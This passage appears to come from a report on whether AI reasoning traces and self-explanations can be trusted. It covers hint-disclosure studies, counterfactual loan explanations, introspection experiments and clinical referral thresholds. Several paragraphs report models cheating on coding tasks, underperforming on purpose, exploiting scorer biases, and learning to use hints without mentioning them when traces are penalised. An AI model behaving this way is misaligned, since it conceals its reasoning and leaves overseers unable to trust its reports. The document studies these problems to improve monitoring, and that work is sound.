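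Another of their arguments is less convincing. When they sampled 16 traces per question from Gemma 3 4B, at least one mentioned the professor for close to 90% of questions. They take the rise in this share from one trace to 16 as a sign that the reports are incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces whenever a single trace has any chance of containing one. If each trace had a 15% chance, 16 traces would include a mention 93% of the time, though a pharmacist normally reads only one.

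If she finds a misread label in the trace, it is worth acting on, whatever else the trace omits. Finding no error is much weaker evidence. In the example with 40 influenced answers and 12 disclosures, 88 traces don't mention the note, and 28 of those answers (32%) changed because of it, leaving chance aside. Reading a trace with no mention of the note therefore lowers the risk that the note changed the answer only from 40% to 32%.

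Results from monitoring fit this pattern. Bürger and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which monitors reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks, and a study by Li and Siegel with mixed results on models that underperform on purpose. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Such traces would help a reader spot problems but would not fully explain the model's reasoning.

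Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores that any capable model can assign by reading a trace. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored high on hard benchmarks. The scores are useful for comparing versions of a model, but a trace with full coverage can still omit something that influenced the output. For example, anyone can reach 11.25 ml from the three correct dosing steps, even if the model copied the number from an old note.

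A builder can also remove possible hidden influences instead of searching for them. Luo and colleagues have a second model list the items in the prompt that the explanation does not credit, delete them and ask the first model the shortened question in a new context. On their questions with hints, the correlation between how much an item affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. In medicine, automatic deletion could discard a fact that properly influenced the diagnosis. It would be safer to compare the answers from before and after the deletion and send the case to a clinician if they differ.

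### What "wait, let me verify" is worth

Traces contain many sentences that look like the model regulating its own reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) identifies a category of these sentences, such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", whose only function is to reassess what the model has just written. The category describes what the sentences do in the text, and most such reflections do not change the answer.

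Language that sounds careful is easy to produce. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) includes traces that researchers composed to contain no information. They are full of lines such as "But wait, let me think again" and "Yeah, that confirms it", which would fit any question. A pharmacist should give no credit to "I have verified the dose", but she can use "11.25 ml × 24 mg per ml = 270 mg" because she can repeat the calculation herself, whether or not the model relied on it.

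Words like "Wait" do sometimes mark a real change in the model's reasoning. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, the model often began the paragraph after an inserted hint with "Wait", "But" or "Actually", then discarded the hint and returned to its own line of reasoning. The researchers had to block these words for 200 tokens to make it engage with the hint. Changing direction in this way is a kind of control over reasoning, though here it could lead the model to reject a correct hint.

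A trace can also record a sound doubt that the model does not act on. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave reasoning models questions that lacked a necessary fact. Most of the models wrote early in the trace that the question might have no solution, but they went over the same definitions repeatedly and seldom declined to answer. Developers can use a program to search traces for such doubts and withhold any answer that follows one.

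### How training and summaries change the evidence

A trace is useful evidence partly because nobody has shaped it to please a reader. Suppose a developer penalises traces that mention a colleague's note, hoping to stop the model from relying on such notes. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the note or by using it without mentioning it. If it learns to use the note without mentioning it, the note still changes 40 answers in 100, but the number of traces that mention it falls from 12 to perhaps 2. The traces are then worse evidence of how the model reached its answers, even though they look better. Baker and colleagues warn of this danger in the title of their 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

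An instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Luo and colleagues told their models to ignore any opinion the user expressed, some answers still switched, but the share of these that disclosed the opinion's influence fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 12.0% to zero for Gemma-4-12B. The instruction probably did some good, because the explanations became more faithful on other measures.

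Rewarding only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the trace, but the trace may still omit what influenced the answer. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning that increased a model's use of hints, its traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model trained to mention planted hints may learn to report those hints without reporting the factors that influence its real decisions. Emmons and colleagues add that a change in a model's architecture could also make its traces no longer useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, are harder to monitor.

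Some providers hide the trace and show users a summary of it. A summary might read "I converted the dose and calculated the volume", which would be true whether the reasoning was sound or faulty. The summary can omit a number needed to check the reasoning, an abandoned attempt or an unresolved doubt. Users also can't cut, corrupt or resample a trace they don't have.

Measurements of final answers suggest how much a text shorter than the trace can leave out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer of an open-weight model. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its visible answer. It did the reverse in only 0.5%, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A provider's summary is based on the trace, so it may keep more than a final answer does, but the provider may also instruct the summariser to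 leave things out.

A hospital can measure the combined loss by planting notes in its own test cases and reading only what the provider displays. If the trace mentions the note in 30% of influenced cases and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the pharmacist sees the note mentioned in 15% of influenced cases. She can't tell whether the missing mentions were absent from the trace or lost in the summary. Before it signs a contract, the hospital therefore has good reason to ask for full traces, at least for the cases it will later need to investigate.

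## Asking the model to explain its decision afterwards

A pharmacist who has no trace to read can still ask the model why it chose 11.25 ml, and a loan officer can ask why a model turned down an application. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it decided as it did. Because the model writes it after the decision, it cannot have helped to produce that decision. A false self-explanation may therefore go unnoticed unless someone tests it, whereas a false step in a necessary trace can lead to a wrong answer that someone notices.

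### What would prove an explanation wrong

An explanation is testable if it implies what the model would do in another case. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, owes £8,000 and started her job four months ago. The loan officer can ask for an explanation in several ways.

| Request | Possible reply | Test | Result that counts against the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
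| Give your reasons | "The job is too recent." | Submit the same case with five years in the job | The model refuses as often as before |
| Say which factors weighed most | "Income counted twice as much as debt." | Vary both over several hundred cases and estimate their weights from the decisions | Debt turns out to count for more |
| Say what would have changed the decision | "With £60,000 and no debt, I would have granted it." | Submit the case with those figures | The model still refuses |

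Each test needs a fresh context, because seeing its earlier refusal could influence the model. The test also needs repeated runs, because the model can make different decisions on the same application.

It is hard to show that a stated reason is false. Suppose another applicant has both a low income and a recent job, and either would be enough for a refusal. A tester who changes one factor at a time will see no effect and wrongly reject both reasons. The decision changes only if the tester changes both. An explanation can also be true but leave out something that mattered, as when GPT-3.5 cited the nurses' skills and ages but never their gender. To catch an omission, the tester has to vary facts that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's postcode.

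Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, regard tests that alter the input as unsuitable for language models. They point out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that a model may answer from general knowledge even after the tester has deleted the relevant facts. Unnatural inputs can also provoke behaviour unrelated to the explanation. These are good reasons not to test explanations by deleting words, but they have less force when a tester replaces one plausible income with another on an ordinary application form. The tester can also measure the background noise by rewording applications without changing any facts. If rewording alone reverses 4% of decisions, changing a stated reason has to reverse clearly more than 4% to suggest that the reason affected the decisions.

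### The loan that would have been granted

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the case that would have led to a different decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, judge it by two requirements. It is valid if the model changes its decision when given the changed case in a new context, and minimal if no smaller change would have changed the decision.

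Minimality requires a measure of distance. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which for numerical features divides each change by the feature's range and averages the results. If incomes in the bank's files run from £10,000 to £110,000 and debts from zero to £20,000, the distance from the refused application is

*d* = ½ × (change in income ÷ 100,000 + change in debt ÷ 20,000).

The model proposes two counterfactuals, and the bank finds two more by submitting all 2,121 combinations of income and debt in steps of £1,000.

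| Changed case | Where it came from | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income £60,000, no debt | The model, asked what would have changed the decision | Granted | 0.35 |
| Income £32,000, debt £8,000 | The model, asked for the smallest such change | Refused | 0.01 |
| Income £30,000, debt £6,000 | The bank's search | Granted | 0.05 |
| Income £36,000, debt £8,000 | The bank's search | Granted | 0.03 |

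The closest granted case is at a distance of 0.03. The model's first proposal, an income of £60,000 and no debt, is valid but overshoots by 0.32. An applicant who hears it may give up, although another £6,000 a year would have been enough. The second proposal, an income of £32,000, is invalid, so an applicant who hears it may get a pay rise, apply again and be refused again.

Mayne and colleagues found the same two failures in seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They reduced three real datasets to two to four features each, which left 1,600 to 1,936 possible cases per dataset. They could then collect a model's decision on every case and know exactly where the decision changed. In the dataset closest to a loan decision, the model judged whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The other two datasets concerned house prices and heart disease.

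| Measure | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, income data | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly minimal, all data | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| o3's average overshoot when valid: income, houses, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When free to choose any change, the models often chose one so large that it was almost certain to flip their decision. Asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest and best-equipped house in the dataset 46% of the time. That answer is valid, but a seller couldn't learn from it which improvement would matter. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to flip their decision.

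Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the failures. Neither rewording the request 20 times nor using other measures of distance made much difference to Llama 3.3 70B. The model's decisions were also stable enough to predict, since 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time across 50 rewordings of the income question. The remaining explanation is that the model may be poor at predicting its own decisions. More capable models did no better in general, and models with long reasoning traces had no clear advantage.

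Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a grade-school problem whose answer is 623, and both solved it. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change their answer, both models said no. The researchers picked this single example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

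Instead of asking the model for a counterfactual, a bank can find one by testing the model on different incomes. If the model grants the loan at £60,000 with the debt unchanged, a program can try five more incomes: £45,000 (granted), £37,000 (granted), £33,000 (refused), £35,000 (refused) and £36,000 (granted). This puts the threshold between £35,000 and £36,000. The search assumes that a higher income never hurts an application. The bank would have to repeat it to find the threshold for debt.

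### Does the model look inward?

Suppose the model attributes its decision to the applicant's low income, and a test confirms this. The model may still have guessed, since anyone who knows how banks work would name income first. Liu and colleagues define introspection as gaining knowledge that originates in internal states and that outside observers cannot access. A guess based on common practice does not meet that definition, and it will fail when a model has an unusual reason, such as a bias against certain postcodes. People need an explanation most in those cases.

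Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have access to how they reached a prediction. Following Sarkar, they argue that the same process produces both the prediction and the explanation, without information about how the prediction came about. However, such access is at least physically possible, because a model stores intermediate results for each token in a conversation and can use them when it processes later tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses these results when it explains itself.

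In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues proposed a test of whether a model has information about itself that another model could not learn from examples. They trained model A to predict properties of its own responses without writing the responses out, and trained model B to predict A's behaviour. If A predicts itself better than B does, A may have such information. But A may just be the better predictor, so B must also predict itself better than A does. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), each model did predict its own outputs better than other models could.

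For some properties, however, mostly of longer responses, the models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or follow-up question would sway them, the kind of influence that makes an explanation misleading. The training did not clearly improve their performance on another test of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may succeed by self-simulation, working out the response internally and reading off the property. A model that does this can predict that it will refuse a loan even if it cannot identify the reason.

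Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison and found no sign of private access. A model's knowledge of grammar shows in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, such as a higher one for "the keys are here" than for "the keys is here". The researchers also asked 21 open models directly about grammar and word prediction. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Part of the disagreement with Binder's results may arise because Binder's models, unlike these, had been trained to predict their own behaviour.

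### Planting a thought

Jack Lindsey tried to test access more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it detected the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he told the model that "thoughts" might be injected, then added a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. It did so before the concept had affected its text, so it could not have inferred the concept by rereading what it had written. Some other models did this less often. Lindsey warns that the rest of what a model says about the experience may be invented.

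Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than detecting the injection. A pattern for "lightning" makes the word "lightning" more likely even if the model isn't monitoring itself, but it has no obvious connection with the statement "someone has injected a thought". However, injecting anything might just make a model more inclined to say yes when asked if it detects an injection, so false alarms matter as much as correct detections. In the prompt used for *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the experimenter tells the model that half the trials include an injection. A model that always claimed to detect one would catch every injection but be wrong half the time.

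Later experiments with open models reproduced part of the effect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds controls for a tendency to say yes, both in general and to this kind of question in particular. The results depended heavily on the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after both controls. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence from Lederman and Mahowald that detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities. A model can notice something unusual and then make up what it was.

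*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a variant in which the researchers altered Qwen-32B's activations only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, so any later report of the change had to draw on what the model had stored. The researchers found signs of introspection in Qwen-32B and two larger models, but the models reacted differently to instructions. A document about introspection helped Qwen-32B but lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An ability that varies this much with the wording is a poor basis for a bank's explanations.

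Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how much a small change in the activations at one layer would, on average, raise the chance of each word now or later. For activations *h* at that layer, it computes

word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)).

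*J* is the average effect of that layer on the final layer, measured over 1,000 prompts. *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words show which topics are ready to appear in the model's output, even if they never appear there.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently picked a sport, "soccer" ranked high. The researchers swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model then named rugby as its choice. They also split the full internal pattern for each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Because the researchers built the lens to find patterns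 that affect words, some link with verbal reports was certain in advance, but it was less predictable that such a small part would account for nearly all of the effect.

In another of their experiments, the model read a passage set in the past and predicted the next word in the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared among the lens readings. It appeared when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model had used the tense in both cases, but the information became available to report only when a question called for it. If loan decisions work in a similar way, a postcode could influence one without being reportable at the time. The lens is approximate and covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so a missing word is weak evidence on its own.

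### Reporting how much each factor weighed

Even if nobody can tell whether a model looks inward, its reports may be accurate enough to use. Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences that no outsider could guess and tested whether they could describe them:

1. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. They drew at random how much each character cared about five features, from −100 to +100.
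2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The examples showed which option the character preferred but never the weights.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated from these the weights the models were really using.
4. In separate contexts, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models could not have simply guessed the weights from common sense. They also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they did not see those choices when they reported the weights.

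Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%, so much of it remained unexplained. The researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe themselves in matching terms without introspection.

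This training also improved reports about choices for 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. A model could do well here using general knowledge, since ordinary ideas about what people want from a breakfast cereal could shape both its choice and its report. The gain shows that trained reporting can extend to preferences the models were not trained to have, but the new choices had the same format, with two options and five features, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test any other kind of decision.

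Untrained reports also seem to have improved. In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had models and 436 people choose between homes that differed in six features, then state how much each feature had mattered. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices less well than people's reports matched theirs, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. People are a respectable standard, because Morris, Carlson and colleagues found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) that they are often highly accurate about such choices, more so than decision scientists had predicted. But most people want roughly the same things from a home, so a model could also score well by guessing sensibly. The test would be harder if the models had unusual preferences.

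### Training models to predict themselves

Zeng, Assis and Wang's benchmark covers a wider range of questions. Its nine tasks include predicting whether an edit to the prompt will change the answer, how often a feature will appear in the output, and which part of the prompt matters most. The researchers compare each report with what the model does over several runs.

The benchmark also corrects for easy guesses by subtracting the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual case. If edits change only 5% of a model's answers, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, even if it has no ability to predict its own behaviour. A raw score of 97% would then count as only 2 points. A bank should make the same correction before accepting a supplier's claim that a model explains itself with 97% accuracy.

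Current models beat the simple rule on some tasks but were far from perfect, and models that were stronger overall were not always better at predicting themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of common functions, saying that this was the usual way to solve the problem. Its code did so in one run out of five. The explanation was a fair description of how programmers write such code, and an outsider would have answered the same way.

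Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the combined score of three small open models, and the gain carried over to datasets not used in training. Training on one task often helped with others, though unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably. Training only on long conversations between a simulated user and the model improved two of the models on the benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model trained to explain one kind of decision will explain another equally well.

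The gains do not seem to come from private access. When Zeng, Assis and Wang repeated Binder's comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself did, although one other pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction. A bank might therefore get a better explanation from a stronger model trained on the lending model's decisions. Zeng, Assis and Wang recommend treating even reports from trained models as advisory and checking them before acting, because an unreliable report can be worse than no report.

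Training a model's explanations may also change its decisions. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the internal patterns for words such as "honest" largely undid the improvement. Training a model to cite proper lending criteria might therefore improve its decisions too. But it might improve only the wording, so the developer has to run the tests on changed cases after the training.

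### Explanations computed from outside

Feature attribution measures how much each part of the input contributed to a decision, without asking the model to explain itself. A program alters the input many times, records the outputs and calculates each part's contribution. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the results for inputs close to the original. Suppose the lending model grants an application in 10% of runs. Replacing the applicant's debt with a typical amount raises this to 60%, replacing the length of employment with a typical one raises it to 25%, and changing the postcode leaves it at 10%. Debt then contributes 50 percentage points, employment 15 and the postcode none. If the model's explanation gives the recent job as the main factor, the bank has reason to reject that explanation.

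The calculation shares the problems with altered inputs that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe, and changing one item at a time misses factors that matter only in combination. It is also slow, because each attribution takes many runs of a large model, whereas a self-explanation takes one.

Analyzing a model's internal activations can reveal things that neither its output nor its self-explanation mentions. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". But like a probe, the lens requires access to the model's internals, and finding "postcode" among its readings would not prove that the postcode affected the decision. To test that, an analyst would have to suppress the activation pattern for "postcode" and see whether the decision changed.

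People may prefer the self-explanation anyway. *Thinking About Thinking: SAGE-nano's Inverse Reasoning for Self-Aware Language Models* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators gave SAGE-nano's accounts of its own reasoning a preference score of 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for LIME. The paper is a weak source, since it lists the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark as 74.6% in one table and 87.3% in another. Even if the preference scores are accurate, they measure only how plausible the explanations seemed to evaluators.

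Herrewijnen and colleagues sensibly suggest using an outside method to find the explanation and a language model to put it into plain words. For the refused loan, the program supplies "income £36,000, debt unchanged" and the model writes the letter. They warn that the model may distort, omit or invent causes, and recommend restricting its output and verifying the result. Code can check that the letter contains the right figures, and an employee can check that it adds no other reason.

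### Acting on an explanation that may be unfaithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a self-explanation can be actionable even when its faithfulness is in doubt, meaning it can help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They propose treating it as an argument for a person to evaluate. In medicine, the model would set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. Several models could generate arguments for different views, which might bring up a possibility the doctor had missed.

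A person who can check an argument in the model's explanation can use it, whatever process produced it, just as they can use a calculation in a trace. If a model writes that an applicant's repayments would take up half her income, the loan officer can check the arithmetic and decide whether the result justifies a refusal.

Elsewhere in the paper, though, Herrewijnen and colleagues call the benefits of self-explanations "downstream of faithfulness" and hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The two claims are compatible only if they apply to different situations. A person making their own decision needs a sound argument, but someone who has to live with a decision the model has already made needs to know what produced it.

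Suppose the model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but its explanation cites a debt of £8,000. She proves that the debt is an error in the bank's records. The officer corrects it and runs the application again, and the model still refuses. Because of the explanation, she disputed the wrong fact and didn't challenge the use of her postcode, which might have been her best argument. If she had been given no reason, she might at least have asked what the model had considered.

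Herrewijnen and colleagues hope self-explanations will help people contest automated decisions, but they accept that explanations alone are not enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions on its own. An applicant contesting a bank's automated decision needs the bank to rerun her case with the disputed facts changed, including facts left out of the explanation. She cannot do this herself, and the bank can do it only if it has kept the original application, the prompt and settings, and access to the same version of the model.

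## Deciding when a clinician must take over

A hospital has to decide beforehand which answers a system may give without a clinician, because nobody can take back a dose that a child has swallowed, whereas an applicant refused by a bank can ask it to run her case again. In each case the system can answer, ask for missing information or refer the case to a person. If the record lacks the child's weight, the system should ask for it. If the record gives two different strengths for the syrup, the system should refer the case to the pharmacist, who can look at the bottle.

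### The referral rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Answering costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. If the reviewer never errs, referring costs *c*. The system should therefore answer only when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, which means

*p* > 1 − *c* ÷ *L*.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 1,000 and a review carries a loss of 20. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1 − 20/1,000 = 98%. At 97% confidence, answering has an expected loss of 30, so the system should request a review. At 99%, the expected loss is 10, so the system should answer.

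Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the clinician decides each referred case herself and an error gets past her in 3% of all of them. Referring now costs 20 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 50, and the threshold falls to 95%. In general, if *m* is the share of all referred cases that still end in an error,

*p* > 1 − *c* ÷ *L* − *m*.

If a reviewer only checks the system's answer, passing every right answer and missing a share *s* of the wrong ones, the threshold becomes 1 − *c* ÷ (*L* × (1 − *s*)). Missing 3% of the wrong answers lowers it only from 98% to 97.9%, and she would have to miss 60% of them to lower it to 95%. A hospital told that its reviewers miss 3% should ask whether that means 3% of cases or 3% of errors.

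Both formulas lower the threshold as reviewers get worse, so more answers go out without review. That follows from the costs, but improving the review may reduce them more than moving the threshold would.

The same calculation can include asking for more information. Suppose the system is 90% confident and the reviewer never makes mistakes. Answering has an expected loss of 100, referring the case has a loss of 20, and asking the ward a question has a loss of 2. In 80% of cases, the reply raises confidence to 99.5%, and the system answers with an expected loss of 5. In the other 20%, confidence drops to 52%, and the system refers the case with a loss of 20. Asking first therefore has an expected loss of 2 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 10, half that of referring immediately.

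A single error cost is too crude for a whole hospital because, as *A roadmap for medical large language models* points out, different clinical errors have unequal consequences for patients and resources. If a tenfold opioid overdose costs 100,000, the threshold for that decision is 99.98%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.02%, a hospital would need about 15,000 cases without an error, compared with about 150 for an error rate below 2%. Referring every case to a clinician is simpler for decisions like the opioid dose.

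The decision to send a case for review should also account for delay. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a reply to a patient that two language-model judges read as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician read the same reply as passing the decision on, and thought the case called for a definite urgent recommendation. A referral therefore needs a deadline and, in an emergency, instructions for what to do in the meantime.

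### Scores that cannot support a threshold

The rule assumes *p* is a true probability, and it also needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 80% confidence to every answer, right or wrong, the rule refers every case to a clinician, and if it gives 99% to every answer, the rule refers none.

A score with only a few values causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 800 dosing answers, and 760 of them are right. The score is perfectly calibrated, and a system with a 98% threshold refers all 800 to a clinician. But 700 of the answers are for routine doses, and 695 of those are right, while only 65 of the 100 answers for unusual doses are right.

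| Policy | Errors that reach patients | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 800 | 40 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Refer all 800 | 0 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Answer routine doses, refer unusual ones | 5 | 100 | 7,000 |

The best policy uses the type of dose, which the confidence score leaves out. Agreement across repeated runs or the result of an outside check could also provide information missing from the score.

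A threshold can also be too low even when the answers above it are accurate on average. Those answers may be 98.5% right as a group, while the ones just above the threshold are right only 94% of the time and should have been referred to a clinician. A hospital should measure accuracy in a narrow band around the threshold as well as in the whole group above it.

### Examination questions without a right answer

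*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a benchmark that tests whether medical models recognise the limits of their knowledge. It has 1,373 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. Each question offers four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports that an ordinary option is right for 1,096 questions and "None of the above" is right for 115 altered ones. The remaining 162 have no answer because they are malformed or concern an organ that does not exist. The 100 questions about that organ come from Glianorex, an earlier benchmark that *Medmarks* (2026) names as a source.

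The table shows how often models chose each of the two special options when that option was correct. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report the GPT-4o figures from Griot and colleagues. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the small GPT-4.1-nano come from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026).

| Model and prompt | Overall accuracy | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
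| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | – | – | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, warned that some questions may be unanswerable | – | – | 44.4–51.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, also asked whether it needs more information | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5, also asked whether it needs more information | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, no warning | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but said "I don't know" far less often. The prompt is the most likely reason, since a warning alone raised GPT-4o's rate of such answers more than tenfold. Asking a model whether it needs more information may act as a similar hint. A builder should therefore tell the model that some cases have no answer. But a warning can also make a model decline questions it could have answered, so the builder has to count those refusals too.

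The benchmark's scoring is strict on questions about the invented organ, because it counts "None of the above" as a failure. Rejecting every offered answer about a fictional organ is fairly sensible and would do no harm in a clinic. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to fixed options without writing any text. On the 100 questions about the organ, Jev chose an ordinary option 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times.

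A clinician who reviewed only the answers for which GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence below 90% would have seen 57 of its 237 errors. Since 148 of the errors were on unanswerable questions, at least 91 of those had a stated confidence of 90% or more. The model stated such confidence for 93.2% of all its answers, and 85.9% of these were right. With an error cost of 1,000, accepting them without review would cost an average of 141 per answer, seven times as much as a review. Of the most confident 53% of its answers, 94.2% were right, and accepting those would still cost 58 per answer. Unanswerable questions make up 12% of the benchmark, probably a larger share than a hospital would meet, so these costs illustrate the method and don't predict a hospital's losses.

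A probability threshold that suits one task can fail on another. Of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9, 93.4% were right on MetaMedQA but only 75.9% on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases with four candidate diagnoses each. For GPT-6 Sol, the share rose from 85.9% to 91.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho call their results preliminary, but a drop as large as Jev's is a good reason to set thresholds separately for each task.

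Missing information is a common problem in clinics. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) measures models' uncertainty on four versions of medical exam questions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of options meant to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. A larger set means the model is less certain.

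Adding the option to abstain raised uncertainty far more than removing the details did. In a clinical system, a missing blood result ought to matter more than a change to the answer options. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because an extra option takes some probability from the others and can enlarge the set. GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove, so some questions may also have remained answerable. Larger models and step-by-step prompting brought little improvement. The models include GPT-4.1 and others of its generation, but newer evidence is consistent with these results. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Cocchieri and colleagues, which found that current models often commit to an answer even when they are allowed to abstain.

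### Cases that the system has to investigate

An exam question provides relevant facts that have already been selected. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, measured how much that helps by turning 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, or request an examination or test, for which a program returns the result from the original report. It must give a diagnosis after at most 50 turns. For comparison, the model also diagnoses the same case when given all the information at once.

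The table gives the share of diagnoses that were right or partly right. In the last column, the models worked from the questions, answers and test results that GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, had collected.

| Model | Whole case given | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
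| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |

All seven models in the study were less accurate, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points, when they had to gather the information themselves than when they were given the whole case. Llama's accuracy doubled when GLM asked the questions instead, so many of Llama's errors came from questions it failed to ask. GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate model when given the whole case but ranked only third when it conducted its own interviews.

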